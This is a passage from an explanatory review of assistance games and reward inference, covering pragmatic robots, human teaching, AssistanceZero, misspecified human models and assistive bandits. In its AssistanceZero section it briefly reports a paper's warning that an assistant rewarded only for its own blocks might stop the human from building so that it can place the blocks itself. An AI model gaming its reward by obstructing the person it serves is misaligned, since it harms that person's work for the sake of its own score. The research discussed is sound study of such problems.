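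This works only if she is reliable enough. Waiting multiplies the odds on soup by e^β, so β must be above 1.39 to overcome the initial odds of four to one against it. At β = 1, the robot's belief in soup would reach only 40 per cent. A second, worse equilibrium exists at every β, in which the robot always makes salad after she waits and the soup lover never gets soup. Neither kind of person then gains or loses by waiting, so each waits half the time, and the robot is right to learn nothing from it.

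Fisac and colleagues also simulated games with four recipes, which the robot initially considered equally likely to be the right one. The human and robot succeeded if they cooked the right recipe.

| Human's rationality | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

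Even a perfect expert failed 29 per cent of the time with a literal robot. At β = 1, both pairs mostly failed because the human acted too erratically. The two columns differ in both the human's policy and the robot's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

### Finding the human's best reply directly

Solving such games was slow because a planner had to consider every way to assign the human an action for each θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this search by using information the planner already has.

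The planner works backwards from the last step. When it reaches an earlier step, it has already worked out possible follow-up plans for the robot, and what each would be worth to a person with each θ. A complete plan for the robot specifies an action now and a follow-up plan for each thing the human might do. Since she knows her own θ, the planner can calculate which of her actions would be best for her under that plan:

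value of the plan = R(s) + γ × the maximum, over a^H, of the expected value of the follow-up plan for a^H

The planner then has to search only over what the robot does. With five actions for each player and ten possible sets of weights, the number of joint options at each step drops from almost 49 million to five. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. They can also replace the maximum with an average weighted by the human's choice probabilities, which extends the method to people who choose noisily and to anyone else whose choices depend only on the value of each action to them.

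In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the standard one hadn't finished after two hours. Malik and colleagues also built the idea into approximate planners, which handled much larger games, including one with about 10 billion states.

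The faster method let researchers study how optimal partners behave. In one game, a sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread, while a tomato soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomato. The robot starts with the meat. An expert who wants the sandwich chooses at random between making meat and bread, while one who wants the soup chooses at random among all three ingredients. If the expert makes bread, a literal robot that began with even odds is only 60 per cent sure that she wants the sandwich.

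In the optimal solution, the human makes tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Malik and colleagues call the waiting pure signalling, since she would do better to make something if she were alone. But waiting may not hurt the pair. With two turns each, they can make four units, and the sandwich takes only three, so she has a turn to spare. The soup takes all four. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the expert and the literal robot failed up to half the time.

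The researchers then tried both robots on 12 people, in a study they call very preliminary. They told participants that the pragmatic robot would treat their actions as teaching and that the other would simply observe. Over all the games, the difference in success was not statistically significant (p = .08). The pragmatic robot did significantly better with five recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one reported choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that people may teach even a robot that doesn't treat their actions as teaching. However, most participants had technical backgrounds, and each game lasted only two steps.

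### Settling the goal in one move

In the block game, a side placement could raise a literal robot's belief in the side shape from one fifth to at most one third, so the robot built the mixed shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the same placement can give a pragmatic robot all the information it needs.

The pragmatic robot imagines a person who expects to be working with a literal robot, and asks what she would do. Suppose the imagined literal robot is slightly noisy, with a rationality parameter of 1. If she places her block at the side, it places its own block at the side 34 per cent of the time. If she places hers on top, it becomes certain that she wants the mixed shape and places its block at the side 88 per cent of the time. Her expected rewards are:

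| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Side shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Mixed shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

An expert who wanted the mixed shape would have been indifferent between the two placements. Someone who wants the mixed shape and anticipates how the literal robot will respond prefers the top, because a side placement might lead the robot to add a second block at the side. The side placement is therefore better only for someone who wants the side shape. If the human is perfectly rational, a pragmatic robot that sees the side placement becomes certain of the side shape, whatever it believed before. If the human's β is 5, the robot's belief in the side shape rises from 20 to 71 per cent, which is still enough for it to place the next block correctly.

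The conclusion relies on the imagined robot making some mistakes. A literal robot that never made mistakes would complete the mixed shape after either placement, so a person who wanted that shape would again be indifferent between the two. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that her preference for the top shrinks exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable. If its rationality parameter were 10, she would gain only about 0.0025 by choosing the top, and her own β would have to be above 500 for the pragmatic robot to assign the side shape a probability above 50%. Designers therefore have to choose how noisy the imagined robot is, independently of how reliable the real one is.

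Their theorem says that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game under three conditions:

- Signalling costs nothing. After the human signals any goal, the pair can still earn as much as they would have if the robot had known that goal from the start.
- Each goal has its own signals. The actions that are best for a person with one goal, when she anticipates the literal robot, are not best for a person with any other goal.
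- Both players are perfectly rational, or close enough to it in the limit.

The policies are optimal because the signal reveals the goal, and from then on the human and robot can do as well as a pair who both knew it from the start. No pair of policies can do better. The computation needed to find the policies grows only with the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of human and robot actions. The algorithm checks whether the signals are distinct and lose no reward, and reports if they don't meet these conditions.

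The most restrictive condition is that signalling must not reduce the person's reward. This holds in the block game, where a person with either goal can signal it and still get the full reward of 2. It fails in the office game, where the person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward to show that she wants a mixture. Giving each goal its own signal also requires at least as many human actions as goals, which is reasonable for two shapes but not for all the houses somebody might build. The robot is right to be certain only if the person anticipates how it will interpret her action. An expert who didn't anticipate this but happened to begin the mixed shape at the side would mislead it.

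### How the robot's policy changes what she reveals

In shared work, the robot also affects which choices the human faces. Suppose it normally warms up the coffee machine before she arrives. If it left the machine cold, an ordinary morning would become a slow one, when the patient person uses the quick method and the tidy person uses the careful one. The robot could then tell which of the two she is, but she would lose 2 in reward that morning if she is the patient person and 3 if she is the tidy one. Leaving the machine cold is worthwhile only if the robot can later increase her reward by more than she lost.

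*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* studies this influence in a game played over many episodes. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds with the policy that is best for her. She has no reason to teach the robot during the episode because its policy is fixed, and the model leaves out any wish to influence later episodes. She therefore acts as an expert in the environment the robot's policy creates. Her demonstrations are context-dependent, because she would have behaved differently under a different robot policy.

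Each of the human's responses gives the robot a set of linear inequalities like Ng and Russell's, and a new robot policy can produce new ones. The paper proves that if the robot could give the human's actions any consequences it chose, some policy would make her best response reveal the entire reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects which joint policy is best. The policy that reveals the reward depends on the reward itself, so the robot can use this result to check a guess in one episode but not to form the guess. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is very strong. A robot can change what some actions do, for example by leaving a coffee machine cold, but it can't give them arbitrary consequences.

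The paper's practical algorithm needs less control over the environment. After each episode, the robot picks a reward at random from those consistent with all of the human's responses so far, and adopts the policy that would be best under it. The average regret approaches zero if, for every wrong reward that leads to a poor joint plan, the human might respond to that plan in a way that is inconsistent with the reward. Each wrong guess puts the human in a new situation where her response may reveal the mistake, even though the robot never acts solely to test a reward.

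In one experiment, a robot and a simulated human moved a cart through a 7 × 7 maze to collect three rewards whose locations only the human knew. The robot could unlock two doors at a time, and the human chose which way to push the cart. After a few episodes, the robot's regret was well below that of a robot that had learned only from the human's response to its first policy. The same was true in randomly generated tasks. When the human acted noisily and the robot saw only single trajectories, more trajectories in the same maze still helped, but trajectories in new mazes helped much more.

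In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot seek out situations where a person's actions reveal their goal. Pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so a robot learns little about which one a person is making by watching them mix. If the robot helps to finish the batter, the person's next step might be to reach for a pan or a muffin tin, which would show what they are making. Ghose and colleagues call such a state a critical decision point.

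The robot looks for critical decision points, where a person's next action reveals a lot about her goal. To find them, it stores several ways she might pursue each goal, averages them to predict her next action, and adds up how much the predictions differ between every pair of goals. It then plans several moves ahead, weighing this information against progress on the task. The person doesn't have to teach, because her action at a critical decision point reveals a lot even if she ignores the robot.

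In tests on a cooking task with up to 30 meals and a game of hide-and-seek, both in simulation and with real robots, the method inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. In the cooking task, a robot that acted mainly to gain information took many wrong actions, while one that passively updated its belief had difficulty distinguishing recipes that shared many steps. The method requires a list of possible goals and assumes the human keeps the same goal throughout.

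### A building game with 10^400 goals

Most of these games have only a handful of goals. *AssistanceZero* reports a much larger game, based on Minecraft, in which an assistant program that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. The goal is one of more than 10^400 possible houses. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and a player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. Correctly placing or removing a block adds 1 to the reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

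PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns a policy directly from rewards, failed at this. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra training signals, it built only about 7 per cent of the house. One of these signals rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which the paper warns could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from building in order to place the blocks itself.

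The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out what the human wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search requires information about what will happen after a move and how good the result is, which an assistant lacks because both depend on the human's plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next, and searches using those predictions. Working with the same simulated human as in PPO's failed attempt, it built 27 per cent of the house.

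The assistant also needs a realistic human to practise with. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them with an expert human assistant, and compared eight models of how people build:

- Two models trained only to earn reward finished the house much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly.
- Three models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The one trained on all the recordings had completed 71 per cent of a house after 20 minutes, compared with 95 per cent for people.
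- Three models used a method called piKL, which searches for high-reward actions but favours those a person would be likely to take. They predicted people's actions nearly as well as the imitators, and the one trained on all the recordings completed 91 per cent of a house in 20 minutes.

The researchers chose this last model and compared assistants that worked with it. One assistant predicted what a builder would do next, like an autocomplete tool. Another started from the same predictions, then learned to imitate the expert human assistant.

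| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Breaking a block is an in-task action because it both repairs the house a little and shows the assistant how high the wall should be.

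This is strong evidence that an assistant can help without being told the goal, even when there are enormously many possible goals. But *AssistanceZero* solves an easier problem than the one Fisac and colleagues set, because it computes the assistant's best response to a fixed model of the human rather than a pair of policies adapted to each other. The simulated builder doesn't adjust its behaviour as the assistant gets better at interpreting it, so the assistant can only learn to use the kinds of teaching already in the human model.

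### Guarantees over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let both the human and the robot learn, and prove how well they will do. The game lasts T rounds, and the human acts first in each. Her θ can change between rounds but can't depend on what happened earlier. A person who wanted tea because the robot had brought her too much coffee would break this condition, and they prove fundamental limits on what the pair can learn in such cases.

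Even with only ten possible values of θ and five actions per player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies, so the players can't try them all. But the robot's policy works like a menu that pairs each human action with a response, and a person with a given θ picks the pair that is best for her. A new pair adds less to a long menu than to a short one, because a longer menu is more likely to contain something just as good. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can find a menu worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best one.

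The human's algorithm plans for both players, then carries out her part. The robot, which doesn't know the plan, keeps a separate learning program for each of her actions and adjusts its response according to the rewards it gets, without estimating θ. The robot can keep up with her only if she rarely changes her plan and it adapts quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues design the algorithms to meet both conditions, and prove that the pair's total shortfall from 63 per cent of the best possible reward grows no faster than about T^(3/4).

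The shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, but slowly: halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets a sequence of her actions specify a new policy for the robot, the total shortfall grows only as √T, and about four times as many rounds halve the bound. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63 per cent unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

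These are worst-case guarantees, so a pair may do much better in an ordinary game. They also require the human to follow an algorithm, which is harder to arrange than having the robot follow one. A real robot could run its part of the algorithm, but the theorem doesn't cover a person who simply does what seems sensible.

### Conventions that work equally well

In the lava example, two opposite codes worked equally well, but only if both players used the same one. The equations for the pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium don't determine which code to use in such cases either. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, and either pairing of colours would work. They point out that people tend to choose "focal points", solutions that stand out to everyone, and suggest that robots should take this into account.

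Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the ordinary expert as the focal point. Both players can work out what she would do and build their reasoning on that, so they arrive at the same convention without discussing it. The block game, however, has no rival convention. A person who wants the side shape can't begin on top without spoiling it, so the side placement must mean the side shape if signals are to be distinct and not spoil the shape the person wants.

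Pressing a button earns nothing by itself, so an expert would press both equally often, and a literal robot would learn nothing from her choice. A person who anticipated this would have no reason to prefer either button, so the algorithm would find no distinct signals for the goals. The players need some other focal point, such as the matching colours, and the robot has to know that people will notice it.

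The human and the robot could also learn a convention by trial and error. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game, a robot that brought the red object after a blue press would get a low reward and try something else next time. A robot in the original cooperative game never sees the reward, so it would have to learn from what the human did next, as the Minecraft assistant did when a player broke one of its blocks.

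## What happens when the robot misjudges the human

A pragmatic robot can infer a human's goal from a single move, but only if the human chose that move to teach the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the robot misjudges whether the human is teaching. In one example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and must work out whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person go to a place she can reach equally well by either route. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, an expert takes each route half the time, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

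Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is fine to cross, then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is an expert, still gives the grass a one in three chance of being fine, because half the experts who could have crossed it would have taken the pavement anyway. If she is actually teaching, the robot has inferred too little. A pragmatic robot assumes she is a teacher, who would have crossed the grass if she could, so it becomes certain that the grass is off limits. That is too strong a conclusion if she is an expert.

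To put numbers on these mistakes, suppose the robot can later take a short cut across the grass. This is worth 3 to her if the grass is fine and −1 if it isn't, while the pavement is worth 0. After seeing her take the pavement, the literal robot expects ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1 = ⅓ from the short cut, so it crosses the grass. The pragmatic robot stays on the pavement. Both robots take the short cut if they saw her cross the grass. Their average rewards are:

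| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teacher | 1.00 | 1.50 |

### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan prove that the mismatch between a pragmatic robot and an expert is always at least as bad as the mismatch between a literal robot and a teacher. This holds in any game where the human and the robot share one payoff, whether that payoff is reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Let H₀ be the expert, H₁ the teacher, R₀ the literal robot and R₁ the pragmatic robot, and let U be a pair's average payoff. The proof takes three lines:

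- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic robot is the best response to the teacher.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as the expert does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best response to the expert.

Comparing the two mismatches requires only the last two lines. The premise about the teacher is mild, since she only has to do no worse than an expert. The premises about the robots are stricter, because each robot has to respond in the best possible way to the kind of human it assumes, which requires an accurate model of that human.

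The theorem compares pairs with different humans in them, but a designer can choose only the robot. Both robots do worst with an expert, and in that case the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one. The literal robot is therefore the better choice for a designer who doesn't know what share of people teach and wants the best guaranteed payoff. A designer who can estimate that share may do better with the pragmatic robot. In the grass example, its average payoff is higher than the literal robot's if more than a third of people teach.

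### The test on people

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which one group crossed a grid and another also tried to show a partner which colours were safe. For each route, each robot picked the most probable of the eight reward functions. The pragmatic robot assumed that people followed the 2018 teaching model, with the settings that Ho and colleagues had found best matched people's routes.

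The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. But with people who were teaching, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one. That difference was not statistically significant, though it was the opposite of what the theorem's first line predicts. The pragmatic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. Real teachers evidently differed from the model, so the pragmatic robot was not the best response to them.

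One possible reason is that some of the people asked to teach didn't. The expert model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent followed the teaching model and the rest acted as experts. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead of the literal one, so this mixture explains only part of the result.

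People might also alternate between teaching and doing along a single route. Milli and Dragan fitted a model that draws each action from the teaching model with probability α and from the expert model otherwise. The best α for the whole group was 0.5. Even α = 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either model alone, perhaps because each model gives almost no probability to some of the actions people took. The pragmatic robot was 97 per cent accurate when every simulated person had an α of 0.5, but 90 per cent accurate when each had the α that best fitted one of the real people, so the differences between people reduced accuracy more than the mixing did. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and that the literal robot copes better with these departures.

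This result comes from one experiment on small grids, with one model of teaching. Human observers of the same routes judged the colours slightly better when they knew the demonstrator was teaching, so treating an action as a lesson can help. The result is stronger evidence against this pragmatic robot than against pragmatic interpretation in general.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

A more accurate model of people may not fix the pragmatic robot's mistakes. Milli and Dragan gave the robot the α mixture, which predicted the teachers' actions much better, but the robot inferred their rewards no more accurately. They then proved that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still lead to less accurate reward inference.

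Their proof is a small numerical example, which we can set in a kitchen. The robot sees one action by each of nine people, three of whom want tea and six of whom want coffee:

| | Opens the tea tin | Fills the kettle | Opens the coffee tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea | 2 people | 1 person | – |
| Wants coffee | – | 2 people | 4 people |

In both Model A and Model B, a tea drinker opens the tea tin with probability 2/3 and fills the kettle with probability 1/3. A coffee drinker fills the kettle with probability 1/3 in Model A and 2/3 in Model B, and otherwise opens the coffee tin.

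The predictive likelihood is the product of the probabilities a model assigns to what each person did. It is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for model A and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for model B, so model A's likelihood is four times as high.

The inferential likelihood is the product of the probabilities the robot gives to what each person really wanted. With either model, the robot identifies what everyone who opens a tin wanted, so only the three people who fill the kettle affect the comparison. The robot starts with even odds on tea and coffee. Under model A, both kinds of drinker are equally likely to fill the kettle, so the robot stays at 1/2 each time and the product is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model B, a coffee drinker is twice as likely to fill it, so the robot gives coffee 2/3 and tea 1/3. One of the three wanted tea and two wanted coffee, so the product is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, and the robot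 infers better with model B. Milli and Dragan's paper prints the last exponent as 3, but only two of the people who fill the kettle wanted coffee. An exponent of 3 would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and reverse the conclusion.

Model A loses even though it matches the behaviour of these nine people exactly, because the robot's prior is wrong. The robot assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular, but twice as many people want coffee. Model B's mistake about the kettle happens to cancel this error. With the correct prior, model A reaches 4/27 and model B drops to 16/125, or 0.128. A designer who corrects only one of two errors that cancel each other can therefore make the robot worse.

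This result can also arise without a wrong prior. Suppose a model is right about the tins and the kettle but badly wrong about which hand people use. It predicts their movements poorly, but the robot's inferences don't suffer because the hand has nothing to do with the drink. Another model that is right about hands but slightly wrong about tins could predict better and lead to worse inferences. In the tile experiment, the teaching model predicted the teachers' actions better than the expert model did, yet the pragmatic robot inferred their rewards no better than the literal one. Milli and Dragan suggest that a gap between prediction and inference may help explain this.

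### Responding to cues

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to a person's cues even if its model of her is inaccurate, which gives her more control over the outcome. Their theorem about settling the goal in one step assumes a human who anticipates the robot, and they report no results for an expert who doesn't. But the rewards in their block game are enough to calculate those results.

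In that game, the pair earns 2 for the right shape and 0 if one of the last two blocks is wrong. When the robot's prior belief b in the side shape is below 1/3, the literal robot builds the mixed shape whatever the human does, while the pragmatic robot builds the side shape if the human starts at the side and the mixed shape if she starts on top. An expert who wants the side shape starts at the side, but one who wants the mixed shape starts in each place half the time.

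With the literal robot, the expert gets 2 whenever she wants the mixed shape, for an average of 2 − 2b. With the pragmatic robot, she always gets 2 if she wants the side shape but only half the time if she wants the mixed one, for an average of 2b + (1 − b) = 1 + b. The literal robot is better for every b below 1/3. At b = 0.2, for example, the expert averages 1.6 with the literal robot and 1.2 with the pragmatic one. Above 1/3, the two robots do the same thing. The pragmatic robot is also overconfident. At b = 0.2, it is certain of the side shape after a side placement, but only a third of the experts who start there want that shape.

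With a teacher, the pragmatic robot always earns 2, while the literal robot still earns 2 − 2b. At b = 0.2, the pragmatic robot is therefore better only if more than half of people teach. At b = 0.05, it is better only if more than about 89 per cent do.

So the game supports the narrower point that the pragmatic robot gives people more control, but not that it serves experts better on average. People can get either shape from the pragmatic robot by starting in the right place, but they can never get the side shape from the literal robot. Someone whose mixed shape went wrong once could start on top next time and lose nothing. This favours the pragmatic robot for people who use it often and notice how it responds, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test whether people do notice.

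### How much harm a small error does

No model of people will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can when actions are continuous, like the amount of milk a person pours. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the robot's model as you like, but whose true weights are far from the robot's estimate. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights.

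This person has a peculiar fondness for exactly the amounts that appear in the data, such as 31.4 millilitres but not 31.3 or 31.5. Spikes as narrow as these hardly change her behaviour overall, but they completely change how probable those particular observations are. Hong and colleagues regard such a person as unlikely, and prove a more encouraging result for smoother behaviour. They assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the weights. Roughly, once an increase in a weight has made an action less attractive to her, a further increase can't make it more attractive again. Then

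average of ‖estimated θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the KL divergence between her behaviour and the model's, averaged over the states she visits, and c measures how strongly curved the function is. Because the bound applies to the squared distance, D has to fall to a quarter to halve the guaranteed distance.

In simulations, Hong and colleagues varied how short-sighted people were, how far they misjudged the effects of their actions, and how much they still had to learn about a moon-landing game. The robot's error in inferring the reward was small whenever its model of the person was close to the person's behaviour. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the robot's model moved from near-optimal play towards the way these people played, its estimate of the reward steadily improved. However, the researchers represented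 the ten people with a single policy trained on their pooled play, so the test left out the individual differences that hurt the pragmatic robot. The study also didn't cover any biases that involved teaching.

Under Hong and colleagues' assumption, the theorem shows only that refining the model lowers an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. This doesn't support their inference that every refinement will improve the learned reward. The error must approach zero as the model becomes exact, but the better of two imperfect models can still produce a less accurate reward estimate, as model A did in the kitchen.

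A robot can badly misjudge a person's rewards if it assumes the wrong kind of human error. In the 2021 simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating every irrational person as a noisy expert reduced the robot's accuracy far more than the irrationality itself would have. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see another one further away. The robot concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much larger than the one she chose.

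### People who are still learning what they like

The robots described so far are designed for a human who knows her own reward weights. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who is still learning what she likes. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. In a kitchen version, a coffee machine offers several unlabelled blends. Each morning the person asks for one, the robot serves that blend or a different one, and she tastes it. The robot observes which blend she asks for, but not how much she enjoys the one she gets.

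If she already knows what she likes and only makes occasional slips, the robot can simply serve whichever blend she has requested most often, and its expected total regret stays finite however long they continue. Suppose there are two blends, she asks for the better one 80 per cent of the time, and it is worth 0.5 more per cup. The paper's upper bound on total expected regret is then 0.5/(√0.8 − √0.2)² = 2.5, equivalent to five wrong cups.

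The same robot can fail permanently with a human who is still learning what she likes. Suppose tea is always worth 0.5 to her, while coffee is worth 1 on 70 per cent of mornings and 0 on the rest. She tries coffee once, on a bad morning, and because she always asks for whatever has been best so far, she asks for tea from then on. The robot infers that she prefers tea and keeps serving it, so she loses an average of 0.2 a day indefinitely. A robot that modelled her as still learning would occasionally serve her coffee anyway. Chan and colleagues prove that if she requests the best drink so far more often than any other, a robot that makes her try every drink at ever longer intervals can bring the average regret down to zero.

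They also found that the person who learns best alone isn't always the easiest to help. A person who follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule repeats her last choice if it was good and picks another at random if it wasn't. On her own she does badly, because she keeps abandoning good blends after one bad cup. But the robot can tell from her next request whether she liked the last cup, so it can do the learning for her. In simulations with 50 rounds and four options, this pair had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. As with an instructive demonstration, poor choices can give the robot useful information, although this person isn't trying to teach.

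Chan and colleagues prove that some such communication is unavoidable. For the robot to pick the best of 16 blends with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, the human's requests must carry at least 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8 bits about which blend is best.

The next table shows how much reward the robot added over 50 rounds, compared with leaving the person alone. Thompson sampling picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. The upper credible limit rule favours options that might turn out well. The Gittins index is an optimal rule for a learner who discounts later rewards.

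| How she learns | Robot knows her rule | Robot assumes she is greedy | Robot assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with some random choices | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored learning made four of the five learners worse off. When the robot instead assumed that the learner followed the simple greedy rule, it helped every learner except the one using the Gittins index, which had little room to improve. This suggests that a rough model of learning is much better than none, but some other wrong models did harm. For example, a robot trained for Thompson sampling reduced the greedy learner's reward by 2.18. All the learners were programs, and Chan and colleagues didn't establish which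 rule real people follow most closely.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a robot that only watches a learner. They assume only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. The robot can then find her best option by copying whatever she did last, and its total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. But no method can reliably determine how much she values the other options, because she may stop choosing them in ways that reveal nothing about their worth.

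The robot can learn more if the human chooses as a noisy expert would, using estimates that approach the true rewards quickly enough. It can then work out the differences between the rewards from how often she makes each choice. If β = 1 and she eventually chooses three blends 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, the first blend's reward is about 0.69 higher than the second's, and the second's is about 1.10 higher than the third's. The robot must know β to calculate these differences, and it needs outside information to fix the overall level of the rewards.

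*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) aims only to recover what the learner currently believes about each option. It argues that, without further information, her actions reveal nothing else about the rewards. The robot would correctly infer that the person who gave up on coffee after one bad cup expects little from coffee, without concluding that she wouldn't enjoy it.

### Learning what behaviour means from labelled examples

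A designer could also avoid writing down a model of the human, but would need more information than behaviour alone. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) recount a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann: many combinations of a reward function and a way of acting on it explain the same behaviour equally well, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle which is right. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore collect behaviour from tasks whose rewards they already know, and train a neural network to predict the reward of any state from the behaviour.

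The network minimises its average squared error, so with enough data its prediction approaches the average reward given the behaviour it has seen. A robot that will get no more evidence should plan with this average. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's performance approaches the best possible given that behaviour. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network is flexible enough, that training finds its best settings, and that people behave the same way during training and in use.

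This approach also avoids the gap between prediction and inference, because a network trained on labelled examples never predicts behaviour. Milli and Dragan had suggested fitting the human model directly for inferential accuracy, but noted that this is a harder optimisation problem. In the kitchen example, the network would learn that a third of the people who fill the kettle want tea and two thirds want coffee, which gives the 4/27 that model A missed.

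Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrators only reached towards the goal without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance between the object and the goal, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods made no progress. The method also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong places, since a consistent error is easy to undo. Random errors did more harm because they destroy information.

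However, the method needs a lot of labelled data. The gesture result used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In the pick-and-place task, with another kind of misleading demonstration, the robot closed 78 per cent of the distance when it had that much data, but only 2 per cent when it had 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each. When the labels didn't cover parts of the space that the robot later explored, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the robot pursued them.

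The demonstrators were also programs with known goals. Researchers could assign goals to real people, as Ho and colleagues did, but people may act differently when they pursue their own. And if people change how they demonstrate once they see what the robot infers, as the cooperative game predicts, the examples collected earlier will no longer match their behavior.

### Assistance without inferring rewards

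A robot might be able to help without knowing what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains a robot to increase a person's empowerment, which is how strongly her actions affect what happens next. The paper measures empowerment as the mutual information between her current action and a later state, summed over time with a discount. Suppose she turns left or right equally often. If each turn leads to a different room, her action and her later location share one bit of information. If a box blocks the left turn and she ends up in the same room either way, they share none. The robot therefore moves the box, without inferring which room she prefers.

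The paper proves a link with reward:

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

This holds for noisy experts if they care about sufficiently distant rewards, if they can reach every state, and if their goals are spread evenly over all the states. The average is over all these possible people, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any particular person. A robot that greatly empowers people must earn them at least some reward on average, but another robot could empower them less and earn them more.

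In the cooking game Overcooked, the robot assisted a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Empowering robot | Robot that infers rewards | Robot that acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
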